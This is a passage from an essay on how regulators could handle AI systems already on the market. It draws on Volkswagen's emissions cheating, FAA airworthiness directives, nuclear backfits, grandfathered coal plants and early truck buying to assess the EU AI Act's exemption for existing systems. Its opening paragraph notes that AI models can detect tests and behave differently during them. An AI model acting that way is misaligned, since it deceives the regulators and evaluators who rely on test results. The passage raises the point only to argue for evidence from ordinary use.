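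A common test would not end the problem, because companies can design products to pass it. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and pollute far more on the road. Regulators caught the company after researchers measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving. AI models that detect tests can also behave differently during them, even if nobody intended this, so regulators would need evidence from ordinary use too.

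Fleet averaging also transfers poorly to AI. It works for nitrogen oxides because emissions from different cars mix in the same air, so a clean car can make up for a dirty one. But if a provider sells one hiring tool that treats women fairly and another that marks them down, the women whom the second tool rejects gain nothing from the first. A legislator could reasonably let providers average the electricity their models use, but not their compliance with equality law.

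A schedule based on a percentage of sales would also need adapting for AI systems. A carmaker builds each car separately, so it can upgrade a quarter of them in the first year, but once a provider has fixed a hosted AI tool, there is little reason to make three-quarters of its customers wait. The percentage could instead apply to the provider's products, starting with those that affect the most people. Enforcement would be harder than in California because AI systems have no equivalent of number plates and most authorities have no list of the ones in use.

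Some AI duties are much closer to exhaust limits. The EU, for example, requires synthetic images to be marked, and a laboratory can measure how often the mark survives cropping or compression. Regulators could require a survival rate of, say, 80% in the first year and 95% in the third, for both old and new generators.

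## How does aviation order repairs to aircraft already flying?

California gave truck owners years to fit soot filters, but aviation regulators sometimes require airlines to repair an aircraft before its next flight. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a dangerous defect, it can forbid airlines to fly any aircraft with that defect until they repair it. Its main tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict aircraft already in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues similar directives.

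### From a defect to an order

The process usually begins with a report. US rules require manufacturers to tell the FAA about many kinds of failure within 24 hours of confirming them, and airlines must report failures too. Under Part 39 of the FAA's regulations, which eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* reproduces, the agency then has to make two findings before it issues a directive:

- an unsafe condition exists in the product;
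- other products built to the same design probably have the same problem or will develop it.

Neither finding depends on the cost of the repair or requires the FAA to show that the manufacturer broke a rule. The agency normally publishes a proposal with a cost estimate and invites comments. In an emergency, it sends the order directly to known owners and operators. The order binds them as soon as they receive it, and the agency takes comments afterwards.

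A directive also sets a compliance time, which can be a calendar date, a number of flight hours or a number of flight cycles (one cycle is a take-off and landing). If airlines must inspect a part within 500 cycles, a short-haul jet that makes six flights a day has twelve weeks, while a long-haul jet that makes one has more than sixteen months. The aircraft that wear out the part fastest therefore get checked first. A regulator could similarly require a bias test before an AI hiring tool ranks another, say, 100,000 applications, so that the busiest tools are tested first.

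For the most urgent defects, the compliance time is "before further flight". Anyone who operates an aircraft that does not meet a directive commits a new violation with every flight. Anyone can propose a different repair or deadline that provides an acceptable level of safety, but they can't use it until the FAA approves it. Airlines can often fly an unrepaired aircraft to a repair base.

A directive applies even if someone has modified the part in question. If the modification interferes with the repair, the owner must propose another solution. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, an authority may first have to establish whether a change has turned an exempt system into a new one.

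### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The FAA issued an emergency directive eight days later, but it only required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual while Boeing redesigned the software. That November, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. The FAA expected it by July 2019.

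In December 2018, FAA staff forecast that if MCAS was left as it was, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's thirty-year life, even with the new instructions, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and Boeing kept delivering new ones.

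A rough calculation suggests why officials thought they could wait. The forecast assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for thirty years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of service. At that rate, about 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July 2019 would have had roughly a 2% chance of a crash. That is already high for a known defect. It also depended on the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to react correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance would be about 20%.

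On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later with an emergency order of prohibition. The order stopped the flights but, unlike a directive, did not specify a repair. The grounding lasted twenty months.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ended the grounding and required new flight-control software that compares two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. The new version can act only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Airlines also had to update the manual and cockpit displays, separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight. Boeing had to build the same changes into new aircraft before delivery, so old and new aircraft met the same standard.

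The FAA estimated that installing the flight-control software would take an hour and cost $85. The wiring was the most expensive item, at up to $10,505, and the total for each of the 72 affected US aircraft was at most $11,610, not counting the test flight. These figures exclude the much larger costs of designing and testing the software and grounding the fleet. Installation may likewise be the cheapest part of fixing a hosted AI model.

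The FAA received about 230 comments on the proposal. Some commenters wanted a third sensor, and others wanted a permanent ban on the aircraft. The agency replied that the repaired aircraft met its safety standards and that there was no factual basis for a permanent ban. It also declined to publish the MCAS code, because people could not interpret it without an aircraft or a simulator, and instead explained how the software worked. An AI model's parameters would be similarly uninformative to anyone who couldn't run the model, so test results would be more useful to most commenters.

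### How much the FAA relied on Boeing

For years, the FAA had let Boeing employees carry out parts of certification on its behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee attributed this to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry's interests.

The committee's evidence is strong, though its majority had political reasons to criticise the agency. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, long enough to lose a real aircraft. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react to such a failure in four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents but could not find any record that it told the FAA. In its December 2018 forecast, the agency therefore assumed that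 99 pilots in 100 would cope, even though Boeing had evidence that an expert pilot had failed to do so.

The FAA's head of aviation safety defended letting the aircraft fly by arguing that the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. That defence is weak because most pilots had not known that MCAS existed.

Before the FAA lifted the grounding, regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped it evaluate the new pilot procedures. A separate board of experts, including people from NASA, the US Air Force and parts of the FAA that had not worked on the original certification, reviewed the new MCAS. The FAA resolved every problem the board considered essential before the aircraft returned to service.

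In late 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and managers face penalties for pressuring them.

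Even after these reforms, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because Boeing workers had not refitted its bolts. This time the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day, but accident investigators later criticised Boeing as well as the FAA's oversight of the company's factory. In September 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again.

An AI regulator would depend on companies for information at least as much as an aviation regulator does. A provider can run thousands of tests on a model before anyone outside sees it. If the company behind the CV-ranking tool discovers that the tool penalises career gaps and doesn't report it, the authority may assume that recruiters will catch the mistakes, much as the FAA assumed that pilots would. Requiring companies to hand over unfavourable test results would help, as would testing by people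 they don't employ.

### The Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, an A320's nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft briefly lost height before the autopilot corrected it, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* links the case to a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark and describes a weakness in the flight controls during intense solar radiation. Airbus identified a malfunction in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers as a possible cause.

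On 28 November, Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, though they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a repair base.

For newer aircraft, the fix was essentially to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airbus (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide were potentially affected, and that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the modification.

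Regulators could be precise because they knew which version of the computer each aircraft might contain. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the published version of the emergency order, covers 2,007 US aircraft. The FAA estimates that only about 550 of them might need work, at $255 each for labour, but had no figure for parts. In April 2026, EASA's *Notification of a Proposal to issue an Airworthiness Directive* (2026) proposed keeping the original duty but letting airlines install other safe versions of the computer.

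The repair was fast largely because an earlier version of the software was available and regulators trusted it. An AI provider that has kept an earlier model can also go back to it, though the old model may have faults that the update fixed. Legislators could require providers to keep the previous version ready for a few months after each major update.

### Fuel tanks

In July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Vapour in the Boeing 747's central fuel tank had ignited, but investigators never identified what set it off.

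The FAA first tried to eliminate every possible source of a spark. It issued many directives and, in 2001, required manufacturers to search their designs for other sources. Progress was slow, and FAA's *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) gave airlines four more years, until December 2008, to adopt special maintenance programmes for fuel tanks.

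Meanwhile, people kept finding dangers that manufacturers' reviews had missed. A badly fitted screw could fall into the electrical windings of an A320's fuel pump. Mechanics left a vent hole open on a Boeing 777, which then flew for more than thirty days with a gap between its fuel tank and the hot brakes. In 2006, a Boeing 727's wing tank exploded on the ground in Bangalore after mechanics had fitted protective sleeving around its pump wires. Early evidence suggested that the sleeving had worn out too soon and allowed a spark.

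The FAA concluded that it was unlikely ever to find every ignition source, so its 2008 rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes*, addressed the fuel vapour instead. The rule required a retrofit of existing passenger aircraft if the vapour in a tank was flammable more than 7% of the time on average. Manufacturers could choose the method, but the most practical was to pump in nitrogen-enriched air, which leaves too little oxygen for an explosion.

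Developers who fix AI jailbreaks one at a time face a similar problem. Each patch stops a known trick, but users keep finding new ones. A regulator might achieve more by limiting the damage a successful jailbreak can do, for example by restricting which tools and data the model can use.

The schedule gave manufacturers two years to design retrofit kits. Airlines then had to install them in half their affected aircraft within six years of the rule taking effect and in the rest within nine. The same sequence would suit an AI rule that deployers can't meet until their providers supply an upgrade.

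Airlines wanted ten years to fit the kits once they were ready, and families of the TWA victims wanted a shorter schedule. The FAA allowed seven years, which would let airlines fit about 85% of the kits during scheduled major maintenance. An airline could have one more year if it used cool air from the airport to ventilate aircraft parked at the gate in warm weather, which makes the vapour less flammable. A regulator could similarly give AI providers extra time to retrain a model if they add filters or human checks immediately.

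The agency exempted existing cargo aircraft and did not require manufacturers to design kits for passenger aircraft built before 1992, many of which would soon be retired. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) put the number of aircraft needing a retrofit at 2,730. The last retrofits were due 21 years after the crash.

The FAA estimated that the rule would cost $1,012 million and bring benefits worth $657 million, including the value of lives saved. It gave the benefits a 26% chance of exceeding the costs and expected the rule to prevent one or two explosions. The estimated benefits depended heavily on how well the earlier measures against sparks would work. The FAA assumed those measures would prevent half of future explosions. If they prevented only a quarter, the rule's benefits would rise to $989 million, almost enough to cover its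 costs. The airlines' trade association thought they would prevent 90%, which would have made the retrofit much harder to justify.

The FAA went ahead with the rule because a practical remedy existed for a rare but catastrophic accident. It pointed out that the rule would pay for itself if, by 2012, it prevented one mid-air explosion of an aircraft carrying 190 people.

### Repairing a defect and raising a standard

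The 737 MAX and A320 directives required repairs to defects in particular models. The fuel-tank rule raised the standard for many models at once, including some that had never had an explosion. The FAA made that rule through ordinary rulemaking instead of Part 39.

| | 737 MAX, 2020 | Airbus A320, 2025 | Fuel tanks, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Repair software that one faulty sensor could trigger | Repair a computer that could move the controls by itself | Make explosions less likely, whatever causes the spark |
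| Existing US aircraft affected | 72 | About 550 | About 2,730 |
| Time allowed | None | None | Half in six years, all in nine |
| Estimated cost per aircraft | Up to $11,610 | $255, plus any parts | About $135,000 to install, plus running costs |

The boundary isn't always clear. One commenter objected that the wiring changes in the 737 MAX directive had nothing to do with MCAS. The FAA kept them because Boeing's review had found that the wires did not meet the agency's separation standards. And the fuel-tank rule grew out of ten years of trying to repair individual defects.

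Still, the difference justifies shorter deadlines for repairing dangerous defects than for general safety improvements. Once a regulator has found a defect that could bring down an aircraft, every flight exposes passengers to a known danger. A regulator that wants to make a reasonably safe fleet safer can give companies time to do the work cheaply, and it should consider whether the money would save more lives elsewhere.

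US nuclear regulation makes this distinction explicit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls a new requirement for an existing plant a backfit. Under a rule adopted in 1988, 10 CFR 50.109, the Commission could generally impose a backfit only if it would substantially increase overall protection and the gain justified the cost. This test did not apply to changes that brought a plant into line with its licence or existing rules, or to changes needed for "adequate protection" of the public, which the Commission had to require whatever they cost. A federal court had struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it allowed the Commission to consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Commission to revise its regulations wholesale, so the test may not survive in this form.

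The 2011 Fukushima disaster led the Commission to use both routes. In March 2012, it ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps, generators and other backup equipment for extreme events, and treated this as a matter of adequate protection. Its staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima. The filters' measurable benefits did not cover their cost, but the staff thought other considerations justified them. The commissioners did not order the filters.

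Based on the FAA's figures, the fuel-tank rule would probably have had trouble passing the nuclear rule's cost test, unless the agency had classed exploding fuel tanks as a failure of adequate protection. A cost test protects owners from expensive upgrades with little benefit, but it can also block protection against rare disasters, because the benefits of preventing them are hard to estimate. Much then depends on what the regulator counts as "adequate", which the nuclear rule did not define precisely.

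AI regulation could combine the two kinds of duty. If the CV-ranking tool marks down people who took time off for cancer treatment, an authority could order the provider to correct this before the tool ranks another applicant. A general requirement for better logging or documentation could be phased in over several years, after an assessment of its costs.

### Would airworthiness directives work for AI?

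Unlike the EU's rules for exempt AI systems, Part 39 lets the regulator act against a product that broke no rule. The FAA's review of MCAS in early 2019 found no violation by Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, yet the agency grounded the aircraft a few weeks later. To use a similar power against an exempt CV-ranking tool, an EU authority would need only evidence that the tool is dangerous and that other copies probably have the same flaw.

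Directives also rely on arrangements that aviation has built over decades. AI has some of these arrangements, and which ones it has depends on how a system reaches its users.

| What aviation has | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Model inside another product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A register of every aircraft | No public register, but the provider knows which versions it runs | No | Partly: cars have number plates and many devices have serial numbers, but records may not show which AI version is inside |
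| Known operators | Mostly: the provider has customer accounts, but may not know who uses its customers' products | Only some, such as cloud companies and businesses that disclose their use | Often, especially hospitals and registered car owners |
| Mandatory defect reports | Partly: some laws require reports of serious incidents | Partly, but the developer may never hear about a failure | Often, under existing rules for cars and medical devices |
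| One responsible manufacturer | Yes for the model, but other companies may have built products on it | The original developer, but not for everything others have changed | Usually the product's maker, which may depend on an AI supplier |

Directives suit hosted AI models well. All customers may share the same copy, so they almost certainly share the defect, and an authority would need to serve its order on only one company. The main gap is in reporting. Airlines report many minor faults, which help the FAA find a pattern before anyone dies, but a hiring tool that treats sick applicants unfairly, for instance, would not count as a critical safety incident under California's frontier AI law.

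For AI inside cars and medical devices, regulators could largely extend their existing recall systems. The A320 fault also involved software inside a larger product, and airlines fixed most of the fleet in days because they had trained mechanics and regular access to every aircraft. A manufacturer that has sold 50,000 devices to small clinics would find it harder to fix them that quickly.

Most of the conditions that make airworthiness directives work are missing for open-weight models. But Part 39 is still a useful precedent for businesses that an authority can identify, because it places the duty on whoever operates the aircraft. A similar rule could require a bank or employer to stop using a defective model until it installed a corrected version.

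A similar system for AI would need a workable definition of an unsafe condition. The FAA can estimate how many crashes a defect will cause, but a biased hiring tool may cause harm through thousands of small decisions, none of which looks like an accident. An authority could set a threshold in advance, such as a maximum difference in ranking between applications that are identical except for a career gap. Without a threshold, providers would dispute orders, and the authority might wait for a scandal before acting.

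An international agreement also requires the country responsible for an aircraft's design to send safety information to other countries, which must respond. This is partly why the FAA could adopt EASA's A320 order the day it was issued, with only minor changes. AI authorities have no comparable arrangement, so a provider ordered to fix its hiring tool in France could leave the flaw in place for applicants in Brazil.

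## What happens when existing products are exempt?

The EU AI Act exempts private-sector providers of older high-risk systems from its new rules because those systems predate the rules, whereas an airline must comply with an airworthiness directive even if it bought the aircraft before the defect was discovered. An exemption like the AI Act's gives an old product an advantage over an identical new one, so people keep old products longer, avoid changes that would end the exemption, and hurry to buy or sell before the cut-off date. Economists have measured these responses, mostly in American power plants and vehicles.

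### Why people keep exempt products longer

Economists use the term "vintage-differentiated regulation" for rules that set stricter standards for newer products. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews why lawmakers like such rules. Building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one. Existing owners are also better organised than future buyers. Californian car owners, for example, defeated a retrofit requirement in the 1960s. Established companies may also welcome strict rules for new products, which raise costs for new competitors.

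Stavins explains the drawback with a model of a machine that costs more to maintain each year. In a competitive market, the owner runs it until a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. Companies buy a new machine only if its earnings over its whole life cover the price. If a machine costs M, earns R a year before maintenance, costs C(t) to maintain at age t and lasts T years, then, leaving out interest:

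R = C(T) and ∫₀ᵀ [R − C(t)] dt = M

Suppose annual maintenance rises by €1,000 for each year of age, so C(t) = 1,000t. The two conditions together give 500T² = M. Machines then last ten years if a new one costs €50,000, and twelve if a safety rule for new machines raises the price to €72,000. The old machines are unchanged, but companies buy fewer new ones, so each old one earns more (€12,000 a year instead of €10,000) and is worth maintaining for longer.

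If old machines are also more dangerous than new ones, a stricter rule can do harm for a while. In 1982, the economist Howard Gruenspecht tested this for the 1981 American car emission limits, using estimates of how strongly buyers and owners respond to car prices and how much the limits added to the cost of a new car. According to Stavins, he found that the limits reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Because people kept older cars, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would otherwise have been, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% lower and hydrocarbon emissions 15% lower than expected without the limits.

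The judges in *International Harvester* feared this kind of setback in 1973, but it turned out to be small and temporary. Cars wear out fairly quickly, though, and Stavins expects more trouble with products that last for decades, especially if new versions are much cleaner than old ones or if the old ones get dirtier with age.

### Old power plants

Coal-fired power plants last for decades. The 1970 Clean Air Act led to federal limits on sulphur dioxide, which damages the lungs and causes acid rain, but the limits applied only to new plants. In 1977, Congress added a permit programme called New Source Review, which in practice required new coal plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million. Congress exempted existing plants because it didn't want to upset their owners' expectations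 and because it thought installing controls was cheaper during construction (Hsu, 2006).

Lawmakers assumed the old plants would close after about thirty years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

Some of those boilers would have survived without the exemption. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that research, estimates the exemption's effect by comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones, accounting for each state's own sulphur limits. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies that about 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year instead of 4%. If those rates held for twenty years, 72 out of 100 exempt boilers would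 still be running, compared with 44 without the exemption.

Exempt boilers also ran about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. Scrubbers are expensive to run, so a company with both kinds of plant could save money by using the dirty one more. An AI provider that sold both an exempt hiring tool and a compliant one might likewise steer customers towards whichever was cheaper to support.

Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. The 2022 draft put the figure as high as $65 billion, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its cost. The draft also found that the exemption did less harm in states that set their own strict limits for old plants.

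Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, used a model to estimate what would have happened if Congress had ended the exemption. In the model, a plant's owner decides each year whether to replace a boiler, add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal. Heutel fitted it to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87% of the boilers were exempt. In the simulation, ending the exemption that year led owners to scrap 350 more boilers almost immediately, and sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995 were about 60% lower. This doesn't show whether replacing so many boilers at once would have been worthwhile. The estimate may also be off if owners with unusually high clean-up costs had lobbied successfully for exempt status.

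Heutel also simulated keeping the exemption but making the rules for new boilers about 10% more costly. Owners replaced fewer old boilers, as the theory predicts, yet emissions after ten years were 10% lower. Companies had mostly cancelled new coal boilers, which would also have been dirty, but kept building cleaner oil and gas boilers. Strict standards for new products can therefore work even if they slow replacement. In this case, the exemption did much more damage than the strictness of the rules.

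### Repairs that could end an exemption

An old power plant lost its exemption if its owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Routine maintenance, repair and replacement didn't count as major modifications, but nobody had clearly defined what was routine. Even an upgrade that let a plant produce more electricity from each tonne of coal could end the exemption, because the company would probably run the plant for more hours, which could raise its projected emissions.

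For about twenty years this mattered little, because the EPA rarely enforced the rule against existing plants. In 1999, the government sued several power companies, alleging that they had passed off major life-extension projects as routine maintenance. The companies thought the EPA had changed its interpretation after decades of tolerating such work. The Federalist Society's *Breaking the Compact*, which takes their side, calls the programme a "backwater" for existing plants before the lawsuits and argues that Congress meant to cover only projects that increased a plant's capacity to pollute.

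One of the defendants, Duke Energy, had replaced worn boiler tubes so that its plants could run for more hours. It argued that the work didn't count because the plants emitted no more per hour than before. A lower court agreed, but in 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could look at annual emissions instead. *Bringing New Source Review Back* (Rabinowitsh, 2008) remarks that the Court isn't supposed to be the final judge of clean air policy, but it had ended up in that role because the exemption was vague.

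The lawsuits gave economists a way to test whether owners avoid work that might end an exemption. In *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) found that owners of vulnerable coal plants invested less in them once enforcement became stricter, but found no discernible effect on the plants' emissions. An earlier version of the paper, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found no effect on fuel efficiency either. The investment that owners evidently put off may have had little to do with pollution. Similarly, an update that an AI provider avoids would not necessarily have made its system safer.

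In 2003 the EPA tried to end the argument with a safe harbour that let owners replace parts worth up to 20% of a generating unit's value and treat the work as routine. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accepted that the Bush administration's policy would encourage some useful modernisation, but argued that it would discourage other modernisation that companies would otherwise have done. An owner who can renew an old plant one part at a time has less reason to build a cleaner one. More generally, they concluded that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness doesn't justify them.

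A federal appeals court struck down the 20% rule in 2006 because the Clean Air Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions. The European Commission could have a similar problem if it created a safe harbour for AI patches through guidelines alone and those guidelines exempted more than the wording of Article 111 allows.

### Buying trucks early

In 2001, the EPA adopted strict limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from new truck engines, starting with 2007 models. It expected the limits to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. The industry predicted price rises of $7,000 to $10,000, and some analysts advised trucking companies to buy trucks before the limits took effect.

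Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimated that companies bought 31,164 trucks early. They compared monthly US sales from 1991 to 2015 with predictions based on the oil price, the size of the economy, the season and the year. In their 2017 working paper, sales were about 4,450 trucks a month above the prediction in the seven months before the limits and about 5,200 a month below it in the seven months after. Average monthly sales were 14,367. The increase and the decrease are statistically indistinguishable in size, which suggests that companies bought trucks earlier but didn't buy more overall.

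The early purchases caused up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes, or about $3,800 per truck. The damage would have been greater if the new trucks had not also led owners to retire some of the oldest and dirtiest ones.

Other studies disagree about how common early buying is. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier engine deadline. The consultancy ERM (2022) examined four sets of engine standards, including those of 2007, and concluded that sales and production figures generally did not support the early-buying theory. ERM compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, a comparison that Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered but rejected because fuel prices and the economy affect sales of light vehicles differently. Their objection is reasonable, although their own method depends on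 having accounted for everything else that affected truck sales in 2006 and 2007.

Truck buyers seem to have bought early again in 2026 to avoid new limits on nitrogen oxides, which apply to 2027 engines. Fully compliant engines cost $8,000 to $12,000 more, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Annual truck order season concludes in August as EPA pre-buy ends* (2026). Orders for the heaviest trucks in the first eight months of 2026 were 111% higher than a year earlier, according to CCJ's *Pre-buy rush runs its course as Class 8 orders cool in August* (2026). The new limits don't explain the whole increase, because fleets were also ageing and haulage rates were improving.

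Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that regulators phase in new standards or reward early compliance, so that buyers don't face a sudden jump in price.

### Will companies rush AI systems to market?

Critics of the EU's exemption expect a similar rush before the 2 December 2027 cut-off for hiring tools. Soares interviewed several of them for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said that the riskiest systems have the most obligations to avoid, so their providers have the strongest reason to hurry. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system launched before the cut-off might stay exempt indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, thought some companies might release risky systems quickly to save compliance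 costs. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also considers a rush of non-compliant systems likely (*AI Omnibus*, 2026).

These are predictions. None of these critics names a company that has launched early to gain the exemption, and there is no public evidence so far that any has. That isn't very reassuring, because the cut-off is still a year away. Truck sales rose only in the last seven months or so before the 2007 limits, and the equivalent period for hiring tools starts in May 2027. A rush would also be hard to detect, because nobody publishes monthly figures for new hiring tools and a company is unlikely to announce that it launched early to avoid the law.

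In one respect, AI providers have a stronger incentive to rush than truck buyers did. A haulage company had to buy each exempt truck before the deadline, so factory capacity and its own budget limited how many it could get. Under recital 39, an AI provider needs to supply only one unit before the deadline and can then sell exempt copies for years, so no later slump in sales would offset the rush.

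The EU's official concern for legal certainty and continuity of use is serious. If a provider missed the deadline, a hospital could lose a diagnostic tool its doctors use every day, or an employer could lose its software in the middle of a recruitment round. But continuity doesn't require an exemption for copies that a provider sells to new customers in 2031. Nor does it require a permanent exemption for existing customers, who could keep their systems while the provider worked towards a later deadline. Hogan Lovells observe that EU product-safety laws generally set a date after which companies can no longer sell non-compliant products.

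Defenders of the exemption can also reply that it won't last, because AI changes so fast that companies will soon abandon their old systems or change them enough to end the exemption. Hogan Lovells considers this possible but doubts it, because many high-risk systems have a narrow purpose and may not need a significant redesign.

Both could be right about different products. A hiring tool that relies on a rented model will probably lose its exemption within a few years, when the developer retires that model. A company that runs its own model or a downloaded open-weight one can leave it unchanged for as long as customers will pay. The exemption could last longest for AI in hospital scanners and other durable equipment, and Stavins's analysis of power plants suggests it would also do the most harm there.

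### When an early launch pays

Suppose the company behind the CV-ranking tool had planned to launch it in spring 2028 and is considering November 2027 instead. If it launches early, it avoids the cost of compliance, but it has to pay for a rushed launch and then leave the design largely unchanged. Launching early and freezing the design pays if:

compliance cost avoided > cost of the rush + (value of updates forgone each year × years on sale)

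The compliance cost is the most disputed of these figures. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. That range applies to systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, and Mills notes that others will cost more. A CV-ranking tool is not already subject to such rules, so €40,400 is probably too low an estimate for it.

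The earlier *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs, according to DataGuidance. If the tool cost €1 million to develop, that would be €170,000.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, put the total cost at up to €400,000 for a small company that needs a quality management system, a formal set of procedures for designing and checking its products. An EU official called the claim false, according to Tech Monitor. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Commission staff left such systems out of their estimate, reasoning that most companies making AI already have one. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up that sells hiring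 software.

Assume the rush costs €20,000 in overtime and extra customer support, a frozen design loses the company €15,000 a year in sales, and the tool stays on the market for five years. The early launch then costs €20,000 + (5 × €15,000) = €95,000.

Suppose the exemption ended after two years. The company would still have to pay for compliance to keep selling the tool, so it would gain only two years' interest on the money, or about 10% of the bill at 5% a year. It would freeze the design for two years instead of five, which would reduce the cost of launching early to €20,000 + (2 × €15,000) = €50,000.

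| Compliance cost | Gain or loss from launching early, exemption with no end date | Gain or loss from launching early, exemption ends after two years |
|---|---|---|
| €40,400 | Loss of €54,600 | Loss of about €46,000 |
| €170,000 | Gain of €75,000 | Loss of €33,000 |
| €400,000 | Gain of €305,000 | Loss of €10,000 |

If the Commission's figure is right for this tool, the critics' fears are exaggerated, because the company would lose more by freezing its product than it saved through the exemption. If the think tank's figure is closer, the company would have a strong reason to launch early. So the industry's own complaint that compliance is very expensive strengthens the case that an open-ended exemption will cause a rush to launch.

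The result also depends on how much the company can change the product without losing the exemption. If a lenient test for significant changes reduced the loss from a frozen design to €3,000 a year, launching early would leave the company about €5,000 better off even at the lowest compliance cost. A provider could also cut the cost of rushing the launch to almost nothing by making its one qualifying sale to a friendly customer.

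With the two-year end date, launching early loses money at all three compliance costs, though only slightly at the highest. If maintaining compliance also cost more than €5,000 a year, the company could again gain by launching early, but by far less than under an open-ended exemption. An end date also has to fall within the product's life. A 2035 deadline would have no effect on a tool the company planned to retire in 2032, but it could matter a great deal for a hospital scanner still in use then.

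The Act already sets a date when the exemption ends for public authorities' systems. Doing the same for private customers' systems would remove most of the reward for rushing products to market, but it would also burden companies that didn't rush. For example, the provider of a tool launched in 2022 would have to retrofit it, perhaps without the original training records, and exemptions are meant to prevent that kind of expense.

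Legislators could avoid part of that burden by setting the cut-off earlier. Under the Clean Air Act, a power plant generally counts as new if construction begins after the EPA proposes a standard, so owners can't avoid the standard by starting to build before it becomes final. If the EU had exempted only AI systems already on the market when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, those systems would still be exempt, but providers couldn't gain an exemption for a new system by launching it in November 2027.

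## Why are compliance deadlines so often extended?

The EU's exemption for existing systems covers more of them each time legislators postpone the high-risk rules, so their reasons for postponing matter. American carmakers met the 1970 limit on hydrocarbons five years late, and both the EU and Colorado have postponed the start of their main AI rules before any company had to comply with them. Officials usually say someone wasn't ready, while critics suspect that industry lobbied for the extra time. Both are often right, because a company that wants a delay will point to whatever is unfinished.

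### How the EU postponed its high-risk rules

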